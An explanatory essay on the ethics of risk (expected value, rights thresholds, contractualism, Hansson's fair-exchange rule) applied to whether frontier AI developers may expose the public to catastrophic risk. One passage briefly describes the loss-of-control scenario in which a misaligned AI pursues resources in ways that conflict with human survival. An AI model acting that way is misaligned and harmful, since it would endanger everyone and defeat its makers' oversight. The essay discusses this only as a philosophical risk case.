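# Ethics under risk and the long-term view in AI ethics

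## What is ethics under risk, and what does the long-term view add?

Ethics under risk, also called risk ethics, is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with actions whose results are uncertain. Its central question is when one person may expose another to possible harm. In the usual example, almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but permissible when the chance is 1 in a billion. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* supports the second judgement by pointing out that people who refused even that chance could not drive at all. The line between permissible and wrong must fall somewhere between these two figures, but it is hard to explain why it should fall at any particular point.

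An ethics that judges only known outcomes does not help with risk. Suppose two drivers cross a town, one recklessly and one carefully, and neither hits anyone. Judging by outcomes alone, we could not tell the drivers apart, although the reckless one did something wrong. Nor could we have advised either driver beforehand, when there was no outcome to judge.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher whose work covers much of this field, complained in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that ethics "still lives in a Newtonian world", in which people can know what their actions will bring about. Moral philosophers mostly left the uncertain cases to decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. They assumed that once ethics had settled how good or bad each outcome was, the rest was a calculation with probabilities.

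The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007, last revised 2022) gives an example that casts doubt on this division of labour. One person throws a brick from a high building at somebody below, and another throws a brick from the same building without checking whether anybody is below. The two acts differ morally, and it is not obvious how a probability could express the difference. *Risk Ethics* notes that people judging a risk also want to know who exposes whom, with what intention, and whether the exposed person knew about it and agreed. Each of the standard moral theories has its own trouble accounting for these factors, and Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, still finds "notorious puzzles" in the idea that people have a right not to be put at risk.

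### Risk, uncertainty and great uncertainty

Part of the difficulty is the word itself. In everyday speech a risk is any situation in which something bad may happen but need not. Hansson lists five technical senses besides, and smoking can illustrate all of them:

- An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is a risk that smokers face.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
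- The probability of the event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is about 50%.
- The probability multiplied by a measure of severity, such as the number of deaths. Analysts who rank smoking against other hazards by expected deaths use the word this way.
- The condition of choosing with known probabilities. The statistics on smoking are so good that a person deciding whether to smoke decides "under risk".

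The fourth sense entered risk analysis with an American study of nuclear reactor safety in 1975. It is now the standard technical meaning in many disciplines, and some analysts accept no other. But it has had almost no effect on everyday usage, according to linguistic evidence cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so analysts are easily misunderstood. An analyst who calls human extinction a large risk may mean a very small probability multiplied by an enormous loss, while the listener takes it to mean that extinction is likely.

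The fifth sense belongs to a scale that decision theorists use to describe how much a person knows when choosing. Someone who bets on a fair die decides under *risk*, because they know the six possible results and that each has a probability of one in six. Someone who decides whether to hold a wedding outdoors, knowing only that the chance of rain is between 0.1 and 0.4, decides under *uncertainty*, because they know the possible outcomes but know their probabilities only partly or not at all.

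Hansson uses the term *great uncertainty* for situations in which people lack more than the probabilities. His paper *Decision making under great uncertainty* (1996) distinguishes four other things they may lack: a settled list of options, knowledge of what the options could lead to, assurance that the experts are reliable, and values definite enough to rank the results. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), he treats the future of nanotechnology, as it looked then, as such a case. Critics feared self-replicating nanosystems that might end up replacing the human race. Enthusiasts promised cheap solar energy and tiny devices that would attack cancer cells from inside the bloodstream. Nobody knew whether any of these things could be built. Hansson noticed that each camp readily saw the uncertainty in the other's predictions but played it down in its own, a pattern also found in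 arguments about AI.

The boundaries on this scale are less sharp than the definitions suggest. Strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins give known probabilities, so almost every real decision is made under uncertainty, and treating it as a decision under risk is a simplification. The simplification is often a good one. For example, an engineer with years of records on a component can take its failure rate as known. An expert's guess at the failure rate of a new type of component deserves far less trust, even though it may look just as exact. Hansson argues that for people outside the field, the possibility that the experts are mistaken may be a dominant part of the danger, and that it is not irrational to take this into account. If he is right, an exact figure from an expert is not enough to turn uncertainty into risk.

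### A small calculation

When somebody does have probabilities, the standard way to use them is to work out the *expected value* of each option. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. With outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The usual rule is then to choose the option with the highest expected value. Hansson gives a case with small numbers. One option carries a probability of 0.001 of an accident that kills 50 people. The other carries a probability of 0.1 of an accident that kills one person. If each death counts as −1 and nothing else matters, the sums are:

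- 0.001 × (−50) = −0.05
- 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

The first option comes out better, with half the expected loss, although its worst case is fifty times as bad.

The figure of 0.05 deaths is an average over many repetitions of the choice. In any single case, the first option leads to either fifty deaths or none. If the choice were repeated 10,000 times, the first option would lead to about 10 accidents and 500 deaths, and the second to about 1,000 accidents and 1,000 deaths.

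The most common argument for following the rule also relies on repetition. Hansson imagines a region that can expect 300 traffic deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. With so many separate accidents, luck largely cancels out, so the region can count on saving about a hundred lives a year by requiring belts. Luck cannot cancel out in this way if the choice between one death and fifty comes up only once, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow expected value there unless the choice belongs to a large group of decisions that the same rule governs. Many decision theorists would disagree, because they have arguments for expected value that start from axioms of consistent preference and do not need repetition. Still, the argument from repetition is the one that most easily persuades people outside decision theory.

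### Existential risk and longtermism

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation could never recover. Some authors use the term only for extinction. "Risk" has its everyday meaning here, so calling something an existential risk does not specify how probable it is.

*Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions made now. *Strong longtermism* adds that in the most important of those decisions, effects on the far future matter most. Longtermists argue that people who will live later count as much as people alive today, and that if humanity survives for a long time, far more people will live in the future than are alive now. Some present choices can change whether those people will live at all, or how well, so longtermists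 conclude that these choices matter a great deal, and perhaps more than any others. Extinction is the clearest example, since it would end the present generation and prevent all later ones.

Philosophers have disputed each step. Some doubt that anyone loses out if a person never comes into existence. Others accept that the future is important but doubt that people today can tell which of their choices would improve it. Strong longtermism requires both that there be many future people and that the effects of present choices on them be foreseeable enough to act on. But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so people can fear it without being longtermists.

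### Why AI brings the two subjects together

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best-known ones are large language models, trained on enormous quantities of text and other data, and systems built around them. The two main fears about them are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person gets a model's help with something harmful, such as building a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer system. In loss of control, a future system that is more capable than people and misaligned (with goals that differ from what its makers intended) might act in ways that conflict with human survival, perhaps only because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources.

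The philosopher Vincent Müller surveys the debate over existential risk from AI in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He reports arguments that misuse and misalignment could each lead to extinction, and disagreement over whether the catastrophe would be abrupt or gradual. He also reports that some philosophers regard the extinction scenario as a myth, while others reply that the sceptics' accounts of how humanity survives are just as speculative. Müller is cautious about extinction, but he expects that AI will change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did if it keeps advancing as it did in early 2026. Avoiding existential risk has become a common theme in the large AI companies.

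A company that trains and releases a frontier model exposes other people to possible harm, as a driver does, and mostly without asking them. The ethics of risk therefore applies to its decision, even if the worst that could happen is a wave of fraud. If the more serious fears about AI are justified, the decision also affects everyone who might have lived later, and these are the people longtermists are concerned with. One would expect philosophers of risk and longtermists to have much to say to each other.

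Discussions of extinction risk from AI long said little about ethics under risk. In the first version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, published on 30 April 2020, Müller remarked that these discussions were "usually not connected to the general problem of ethics under risk", and pointed to Hansson's work as an example of what they were missing. He added that the long-term view had methodological challenges of its own, but did not spell them out there.

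The revised entry's section on existential risk no longer includes the remark. Müller now discusses *fanaticism* there, the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough gain or loss can outweigh any certain moderate one, and says that discussion of existential risk often goes together with some version of this view. He also notes that erring toward too much risk and erring toward too much caution both have downsides. In 2020 he wrote that for this literature it hardly matters whether the catastrophe comes in 30, 300 or 3,000 years. In a smaller change, the revision lowers the shortest of the three intervals to 3 years.

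The entry still cites Hansson, but in a different section, on responsibility. Müller takes from him the need to find out who is exposed to a risk, who may benefit and who decides. Readers now find both traditions in one article but still have to connect them on their own. Müller also warns against treating AI ethics as entirely a matter of risk, partly because some ethical considerations have nothing to do with consequences. That is a fair objection to risk analysis in the narrow sense of probability times severity, but it applies much less to Hansson, who criticizes risk analysis for the same reason.

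Hansson's approach may not carry over directly to the far future. Decisions about the far future differ from the driver's in that the people affected are absent, the probabilities are unreliable, and the stakes are vast.

A pedestrian can object to fast traffic, vote for a lower speed limit or sue after an accident. Most pedestrians also ride in cars, so they get something in return for the danger. A person born three centuries from now can do none of this, and cannot give or refuse consent to today's decisions. If humanity went extinct, it is unclear who the victims among later generations would be, because those people would never exist.

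The probabilities are hard to estimate because there is so little data. A traffic authority can use crash statistics to predict roughly what a change in the speed limit will do. There are no statistics on human extinction, and a new kind of AI system has no long record of use, so any figure for the chance that it leads to catastrophe rests largely on judgement. Over centuries, the situation comes closer to what Hansson calls great uncertainty, in which even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

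A region that misjudges its seat-belt policy can correct it the following year. Hansson points out that some losses, such as those from nuclear war, are too extreme for good and bad luck ever to balance out, even if everyone always maximised expected value. Extinction is at least as clear a case, since nobody would be left to make the next decision. Errors in the probabilities also matter much more when the stakes are this large. If one expert puts the chance of extinction from a project at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 10 million, their expected losses differ by a factor of a thousand. The first estimate might mean that nobody should start the project, and the second that it needs little further review, but there is no accident record to show which expert is right.

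## Why do standard moral theories have trouble with risk?

Philosophers who leave risk to decision theory assume, usually without saying so, that the probabilities and values of a gamble's outcomes are enough to determine its value, with no further ethical judgment. Hansson calls this the conventional wisdom and thinks it is "grossly misleading".

This division of labour overlooks what Hansson calls the *mixture appraisal problem* (in 2004 he still called it the causal dilution problem). A moral theory judges actions with known results to be forbidden, permitted, or better or worse than one another. The problem is to work out from these judgements what the theory implies about an action that could have any of several results. Hansson denies that arithmetic can solve this problem.

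Under the division of labour, we treat our judgements of outcomes that are certain as reliable and derive our judgements of risky acts from them. But in many areas people have more experience of uncertain prospects than of certain ones, so Hansson sees no good reason to replace their judgements about, say, drunk driving with derived ones. He would rather have people adjust both sets of judgements to each other until the tension between them shrinks. He also thinks that the same values for outcomes can fit several incompatible attitudes to gambles.

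The rest of the argument is that the formula omits morally relevant facts, such as who bears the risk. It matters morally whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn myself a fortune, even if the chance of death and the size of the fortune are the same.

A natural reply from decision theorists is to describe the outcomes more fully. For example, "a pedestrian dies" becomes "a pedestrian dies because a driver wanted to save two minutes", which is given a worse value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that such descriptions can include intentions and infringed rights, but maintains that they still leave out the wrongness of taking the risk, because that wrongness is not a property of any one possible outcome. Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, disagrees. He treats an outcome as a complete history of the world, including the act itself, and argues that when a soldier kills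 an innocent person, the killing is more wrongful the more likely it was beforehand that the victim would be innocent. On this view, the risk taken is one of the facts that determine the outcome's value.

Lazar seems right that the formula can be kept in this way, but doing so gives up the division of labour. To put a value on "a pedestrian dies after the driver took a 1 in 10 chance of killing her", somebody must already have judged how bad it is to take that chance, so ethics has to deal with risk before the calculation can start.

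In *Difficulties for Moral Theories*, a chapter of his 2013 book *The Ethics of Risk*, Hansson remarks that philosophers have made few systematic attempts to apply moral theories to risk. A critic therefore has to work out how each theory could deal with it.

### Utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge actions only by their consequences, and they measure the goodness of a consequence by its *utility*. Their simplest answer to the mixture appraisal problem is *actualism*, on which the value of a risky action is the utility of what actually happens. Hansson tests it on an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single, very heavy transport crosses it. Without reinforcement, there is a 50% risk that the bridge will fall. She does nothing and the bridge holds, so according to actualism she did the right thing.

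This verdict is hard to believe, and it comes too late to help the engineer. An actualist can answer that a theory of what makes actions right doesn't also have to be a guide to making decisions. If only actual pleasure and suffering matter, then uncertainty is a fact about the engineer's knowledge and has no moral importance of its own. This position is consistent, but the engineer still has to decide before the transport arrives. The actualist therefore needs a second theory of how she should decide, and that theory has all the same difficulties with risk.

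That second theory is nearly always expected utility maximisation, which works well in the bridge case. If a collapse would cost 100 times as much as the reinforcement, doing nothing has an expected loss of 50 and reinforcing has a loss of 1.

Adding up expected losses becomes a problem when the losses fall on different people. Hansson imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will stop the leak but has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion, or let the gas out, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. Sending in the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so to minimize expected deaths the manager must send him in. Many people would accept that conclusion because it saves about nine lives in expectation. Hansson claims only that a rational person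 could reject it, because sending the repairman in would be unfair to him and infringe his rights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version with closer numbers. One option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01, so the expected deaths are 0.9 and 1.0. The rule requires us to expose one person to almost certain death to prevent a tenth of a death on average. If the hundred risks are independent, spreading them out gives about a 37% chance that nobody dies, compared with 10% for the first option. Expected utility gives no weight to the concentration of risk on one person or to the chance that nobody dies, because only the average counts.

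The rule also forbids special caution about disasters. If all deaths count equally, we may not prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies to a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die, since the first carries 0.001 expected deaths and the second only 0.0005. This is less clearly a fault in the rule. *Risk Ethics* mentions that some people welcome this as a protection against costly over-caution.

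The question of who gains is harder for utilitarians to set aside. Hansson's example is a polluting plant in Sweden that benefits the whole country while its neighbours carry all of the health risk. Suppose the benefits come to 100 units and the expected health losses to 40:

| | Benefit | Expected health loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 5 | 40 | −35 |
| Everyone else | 95 | 0 | +95 |
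| Whole country | 100 | 40 | +60 |

An analyst who maximises expected utility looks only at the last figure and approves the plant. That figure would be the same if the neighbours received most of the benefit, if they had invited the plant in, or if the government had put it there over their protests.

Utilitarians can respond by counting unfairness as bad in itself, or by giving extra weight to the losses of people who are already badly off. The balance for the country might then turn negative. But they are no longer just adding up welfare regardless of whose it is, and they have to set the extra weights using the same intuitions about fairness that the sum was meant to replace.

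Utilitarians can also keep their measure of outcomes and drop the averaging. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that criticism of expected utility does not necessarily apply to utilitarianism, because a utilitarian could adopt another rule, such as *maximin*, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. But maximin ignores probabilities. Careful and reckless drives across town have the same worst outcome, a dead pedestrian, so maximin ranks them equally even though the reckless drive is more likely to kill someone.

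A third response is to defend expected utility directly. Decision theorists start with a few axioms for consistent preferences over gambles, such as transitivity (if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C). They then prove that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. A critic of expected utility must therefore reject an axiom.

However, the theorem does not settle the repairman's case. As Lazar observes, the axioms require little more than consistency, so even a moral monster can satisfy them. The theorem does not show that the utilities must be sums of everybody's welfare. A manager who would rather spread the risk can treat "dying after the manager singled him out" as a worse outcome than "dying by bad luck as one of a hundred" and still satisfy every axiom.

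Lazar also discusses an argument by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne that does not rest on these axioms. They hold that an extra 0.01 of probability should count the same whether it raises the chance of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.11 or from 0.9 to 0.91, and argue that anyone who agrees is committed to maximising expected utility. Lazar accepts the premise but calls their support for it table-thumping, and he denies that deontologists have to maximise. Someone who thinks it especially bad to push one person close to certain death will reject the premise.

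Finally, utilitarians can apply the rule to large bundles of decisions instead of single ones, so that most people gain from some of the decisions even if they lose from others. This answers much of the complaint about the plant, as long as the same people do not lose every time. But someone has to choose the bundles, and Hansson shows that the choice affects the result. Protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority depending on whether officials group it with other radiation problems or with other workplace hazards.

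### Duties and rights

*Deontologists* hold that some actions are wrong even when they would have the best results. For example, a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Many deontologists express this in terms of rights, which seem well suited to protecting the repairman and the plant's neighbours. But philosophers usually formulate duties and rights for actions whose nature is known, such as killing someone or breaking a promise. These formulations don't cover an action that only might kill someone.

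The American political philosopher Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked how slight a probability "of a harm that violates someone's rights also violates his rights" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

On the strictest view, any probability of violating a right counts as violating it. If you have a right that I do not kill you, then you also have a right that I do nothing that raises the chance that I kill you. I could not drive in your town, or cook with gas in the flat below yours. Often I could not permissibly do anything, since even staying at home carries some chance of harming somebody. As Hansson puts it, such a strict reading would make human society impossible.

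The obvious fix is to set a threshold *t*, greater than 0 and less than 1, and forbid an action only if the probability that it violates the right is above *t*. Nozick thought that a rights theorist could not believe in such a threshold. In the natural rights tradition, "stealing a penny or a pin or anything from someone violates his rights". The tradition therefore has no minimum size for harms that are certain, which makes it hard to justify a minimum probability. Hansson admits that the analogy is imperfect, because a small chance of a large harm is not the same as a small harm. He still thinks it is relevant, because rights protect people so uncompromisingly that the theory gives no basis for choosing a threshold. Tarsney raises the same worry in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. It is hard to believe that an action could be entirely innocent at a probability of 0.27 and strictly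 forbidden at 0.28.

A threshold's verdicts on separate acts can also conflict with its verdict on those acts taken together. Smith and Jackson (2006) made this objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, using a case that Tarsney retells. Two skiers are coming down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten innocent people, and you can stop a skier only by shooting him. Your moral theory requires you to kill deliberate attackers in defence of others, but absolutely forbids you to kill an innocent person who poses a threat without knowing it. You are not sure whether each skier is a deliberate attacker or an innocent threat.

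Let the threshold be 5%, and let each skier have a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other. Then you ought to shoot the first skier, and you ought to shoot the second. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 0.078,

or about 8%, which is over the threshold. So you ought not to shoot both. The theory has told you to do each of two things and forbidden you to do the pair.

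Longer series make the problem worse. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and a quarrying firm sets off blasts that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing a passer-by. Every single blast is permissible. If the blasts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* blasts kills somebody is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ:

| Number of blasts | Chance of at least one death |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.15% |
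| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 5,000 | 92% |

The third blast already takes the total over the 0.1% threshold. The firm's defenders could apply the threshold to the whole series instead, but then they have to define the series, which might be a day's work, the life of the quarry, or all the blasting in the country. The longer the series, the closer the threshold comes to the strict prohibition it was supposed to replace.

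In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that the sum is the wrong measure because constraints protect individual persons, and no further person made up of both skiers has an 8% complaint. If each skier's own chance of innocence is low enough, shooting both wrongs neither. This reply fits the spirit of rights theories well.

This reply has a problem in the gas leak case. If the threshold is above 0.001, letting out the gas violates none of the 10,000 neighbours' rights, although about ten of them will probably die. A deontologist who objects to those deaths has to appeal to something other than the neighbours' rights. The reply also doesn't help when repeated small risks fall on one person. A woman who walks past the quarry at every blast can complain about her total risk, even if the risk from each blast is below the threshold.

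Tarsney instead proposes that deontologists judge each choice in the skier problem separately, with no independent verdict on combinations. You may shoot both skiers because you may shoot each one. This implies that you may kill both with a single bullet if you could also have shot them one at a time, but not if the single bullet is your only option. Tarsney calls this conclusion extremely counterintuitive, but thinks that an absolutist has to accept something at least as bad somewhere.

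His account of where a threshold could come from is more successful. In his example, you have a ticket for a big game this afternoon, but you cannot remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house, and you cannot reach her. Keeping a binding promise is better than any private pleasure, and breaking one is worse than any private loss. Going to the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5.

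| | You promised | You did not promise |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | best possible | 5 |
| Go to the game | worst possible | 20 |

One option *stochastically dominates* another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Suppose the probability that you promised is exactly 0.5. Painting is certain to reach 5, while the game has only a 0.5 chance of doing so. Both have a 0.5 chance of reaching 20, and only painting has any chance of the best result. Painting therefore dominates, and it is hard to think of a reason for choosing a dominated option. If the probability of a promise drops to 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of reaching 20 and painting only 0.49, so painting no longer dominates. The threshold of 0.5 follows from a principle that nearly everyone accepts, so nobody has to choose it.

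The threshold changes if other things are uncertain. When there is also a one in three chance that your team will lose and you will have a miserable afternoon, it falls to 0.4. But in simple cases it does not depend on how serious the duty is, which is a serious problem. A threshold of 0.5 may be tolerable for white lies, but a judge who sentences people with a 0.49 probability of innocence is doing something terrible. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum standard, and that deontologists may add stricter principles for graver duties. They would need another justification for those principles, and would again have to explain where the threshold comes from.

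Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers the proposal that people should ignore sufficiently improbable outcomes, which would let absolutist theories give usable guidance about ordinary small risks. Lazar's objection to ignoring small probabilities applies here. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any outcome with a probability under 0.01. The probability of bad weather may be well above that, but he can divide bad weather into many cases, by wind speed, direction and temperature, until each case falls below 0.01 and he may ignore them all. Whether the burn is permitted then depends on how he divides up the possibilities.

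### Deontological decision theory

Lazar himself proposes giving up thresholds and weighting a moral reason in proportion to its probability. A 1% chance of killing someone gives you a reason not to act that is one hundredth as strong as if the killing were certain. He calls this *linear discounting*. He also assumes that moral reasons are comparable, so that we can rank the reasons for and against an action.

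Some deontologists deny that a life can be compared with, say, the beauty of a landscape. Lazar argues that they cannot maintain this once they take small risks into account. Suppose you could save a national park from mining by setting off an explosion that has a small chance of killing an innocent person. If you think a small enough chance would be acceptable, you have already compared the two. As the chance rises, at some point the risk will weigh about as much as the park. From that chance, you can work out how a certain death compares with the park. If the two were incomparable, even a remote chance of a death would leave you with no rational way to choose. Anyone who accepts ordinary driving has in effect already made a comparison of this kind.

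Lazar is still not a utilitarian. He allows for *agent-relative* reasons, which have special force for a particular person. I have a stronger reason not to kill than to prevent killings by others, and a stronger reason to rescue my own child than a stranger's. He also rejects the rule that we must always choose the option with the highest score. If I have the last ticket to a play that you would enjoy slightly more than I would, giving it to you has the better outcome, but I am not obliged to.

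Such permissions conflict with the axioms behind expected utility. Lazar borrows an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself. You may save the child at that risk rather than keep an appointment. But you may not play golf rather than keep the appointment. A deontologist who accepts all three judgements cannot adopt the standard theory unchanged, and Lazar adopts its way of weighing reasons but not its rule of choice.

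Philosophers still disagree about what should be weighted by probability. Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes two approaches. In the first, we judge how wrong the action would be in each possible situation, then weight those verdicts by how probable each situation is. In the second, we weight the reasons that would apply in each situation by its probability and reach a verdict only at the end.

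Discounting answers Nozick's question without setting a threshold. The case against an action grows steadily with the risk, so no particular probability turns a permissible act into a violation, and the benefits of acting can outweigh that case while the risk is small. But this makes rights much less firm. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar considers a choice between saving one person's life and sparing a multitude a minor headache. Like many deontologists, he thinks we should save the life however many headaches there are. But he concedes that if the person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, at some point we must prevent the headaches. Similarly, it is permissible to drive to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, although the driver might kill someone on the way. If enough people make such trips, somebody will almost certainly die for the sake of these minor benefits.

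Lazar believes that a suitable principle can keep the verdict on certain death and still allow the trips. He tries five versions and finds the last most promising. Tarsney is not persuaded by the general approach. He thinks deontologists who give duties finite weights and multiply them by probabilities have given up most of what made their theory distinctive. That description seems fair, but it may not be a decisive objection. A person who permits driving has already accepted that an ordinary benefit can justify a small chance of killing, and discounting makes this exchange explicit. The deeper worry is that separate verdicts on repeated choices can add up to something no deontologist would have approved in advance. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) himself found shortcomings in a simple expected-value approach to repeated decisions.

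### Contract theories

Contract theorists hold that moral rules get their authority from agreement among the people who live under them. Agreement seems to be a promising test of whether a risk is acceptable, because people can agree to a gamble as well as to a certain outcome. For example, the neighbours of the Swedish plant could say whether their share of the benefits is worth the danger.

If the test is actual agreement, every affected person has a veto. You could stop me from driving in your town, and I could stop you from heating your house with coal because the smoke slightly endangers my health. Hansson describes the result as "a society of stalemates". Unanimity is nearly impossible to get in a large group even when almost everyone is willing. If 10,000 townspeople decide independently and each has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about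 1 in 22,000. When every option, including leaving things as they are, puts somebody at risk, requiring unanimous consent can rule out all of them.

Most contract theorists therefore ask what people would agree to under ideal conditions. In the best-known version, by the American philosopher John Rawls, people choose the rules of their society without knowing which position they will occupy in it. Nobody can then hold out for a private advantage, so the veto does no harm. But these people face a gamble, since they may turn out to be rich or poor, and the theorist has to decide how they respond to it.

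Rawls held that people who didn't know their own place in society would use maximin, because they would know nothing about the probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi, who had discussed the same problem before Rawls, assumed that each person would have an equal chance of being anyone and would maximise expected utility. Suppose that in one society a fifth of the people are migrant workers with a welfare of 2 and everyone else has 10, while in another society everyone has 5. Harsanyi's choosers would pick the first society, because its expected welfare is 8.4, while Rawls's would pick the second, because its worst position is better.

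Hansson concludes that the agreement contributes very little. If everyone behind the veil applies the same rule for gambles, they will agree, but the rule will have solved the problem without the contract. If they apply different rules, nobody has shown that they would agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that ignorance of one's social position is quite unlike uncertainty about a chemical or a power plant, so imagining that we don't know our position gives us no new tool for judging such risks.

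A better reply is for contractualists to ask whether each person, knowing their own situation, would have a reasonable objection to a rule that permits the risk. This requires neither a vote nor a veil of ignorance, and a trivial objection to other people's driving is no longer enough to rule it out. But contractualists disagree about whether to judge an objection *ex ante*, by a person's prospects beforehand, or *ex post*, by the harm that some people actually suffer. Someone exposed to a 1 in a million chance of death has a weak complaint beforehand, but a very strong one if the risk kills them.

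*Risk Ethics* describes the underlying conflict as one between two principles. The collectivist principle permits exposing a person to a risk if the benefits, to that person or to anyone else, outweigh it. Under the individualist principle, only benefits to the exposed person count. Utilitarians who maximise expected utility are committed to the first principle, which condemns the repairman. Requiring actual consent comes close to the second, which allows a few people to block projects that nearly everyone needs. Hansson tries to find a position between them by proposing a right against exposure to risk that gives way to fair exchanges of risks and benefits.

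## When may an AI developer expose other people to a risk?

Hansson proposes that everyone has a *prima facie* moral right, meaning one that can be overridden, not to be exposed to risk by others. In his view, the exposure is justified only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, so a large benefit to society is not enough.

Road traffic fits this description fairly well. You and I endanger each other by driving. If we both stopped, we would be a little safer but much worse off overall, so each of us can accept the danger from the other in exchange for being able to drive. People who never drive still benefit from deliveries, buses and ambulances. The arrangement doesn't cover reckless driving, because letting everyone drive recklessly would leave nearly everyone worse off. Hansson's rule therefore gives a reason to distinguish careful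 from reckless driving, though it doesn't fix an exact probability of harm.

People in such a system can exchange different kinds of risk, and they can also exchange a risk for a benefit. In the example of the polluting plant in Sweden, the neighbours lose 35 units on balance and the rest of the country gains 95. As it stands, the plant violates the neighbours' rights, however large the net national gain is. If the rest of the country gave the neighbours 40 of its 95 units, the neighbours would gain 5 on balance and the others would keep 55, so the plant would at least benefit everyone.

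A person's right can still create duties toward them when other considerations outweigh it. A careful driver who hits you has acted permissibly, but still owes you help and probably compensation. Similarly, a company with a good case for exposing people to a risk may still have a duty to tell them about it and try to reduce it.

The word "system" is the vaguest part of the rule. A company could excuse almost anything by claiming to belong to a system as wide as modern industry, from which almost everyone gains. But if we define the system as a single project, hardly any project will benefit everyone it endangers. The rule is most useful where people can identify an actual exchange, as they can with traffic.

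### Does AI development meet the conditions?

A company that trains a frontier model may endanger billions of people, hardly any of whom endanger the company in return. Its defenders can answer that people have long let one another open factories and sell new medicines because the results have mostly been good for everyone, and that AI development is part of this practice. Even Häggström (2025), a severe critic of the AI companies, grants in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that technological progress has created a great deal of wealth.

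This defence seems reasonable for harms such as fraud or faulty advice. Courts can make a company pay for these, and legislators can change the rules afterwards. The defence is much weaker for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody could compensate the victims and the practice would end.

Whether the system is equitable depends on who benefits. Shareholders and paying users gain most directly. Other people may gain later from better medicine or cheaper goods, but some will lose. Häggström expects AI to severely disrupt every part of the labour market even if the companies' plans succeed and no catastrophe follows. A translator who lost her income to AI would have faced the same risk of catastrophe as everyone else, and unless somebody compensated her, being exposed to that risk would not have worked to her advantage.

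The condition about advantage is also hard to meet because people have different amounts to lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a new system has a 1% chance of killing everyone soon. A 20-year-old who could otherwise expect to live 60 more years would lose about seven months of life expectancy, while an 80-year-old who could expect nine more would lose about one month. If the system also led to medical advances that added two months to everyone's life expectancy, the older person would gain overall and the younger one would lose. An analyst who adds up life-years could offset the younger person's loss with the older person's gain, but Hansson's rule doesn't allow that.

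Whether the exposure is justified also depends on what it is compared with, which is harder to settle. Compared with a world that never gets advanced AI, the benefits might be large enough to justify the risk for nearly everyone. But if people could have the same benefits five years later with a tenth of the risk, the additional risk would only get them those benefits sooner. The developer would then have to justify the additional risk by the value of an earlier start, not by the benefits of AI as a whole.

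Developers often reply that if they slowed down, a less careful competitor would take the lead. Häggström counts this among the companies' likely motives and compares it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by not cooperating but all end up worse off. The reply could excuse a single company if the danger really would be the same without it. But every company can say this about the others, so each could pass the test while the industry as a whole made everyone worse off. It therefore makes more sense to apply the rule to the industry.

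Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. This fits Hansson's rule, because whoever wants to override a right has to show that its conditions hold. The standard is demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes severe limits on our knowledge of unique complex systems such as the climate or the world economy, and a powerful AI system would be no easier to predict once deployed. On present evidence, AI companies could meet Hansson's conditions for many ordinary harms if they paid for the damage and shared the benefits. But nobody has shown that being exposed to the risk of a global catastrophe works to each person's advantage.

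### Why not simply ask people?

Much of this would be unnecessary if everybody agreed to the risk. Häggström begins with a case in which it is easy to ask for consent. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would naturally refuse. If you have 40 years left to live, the jump would shorten your life expectancy by about 146 days to save five minutes.

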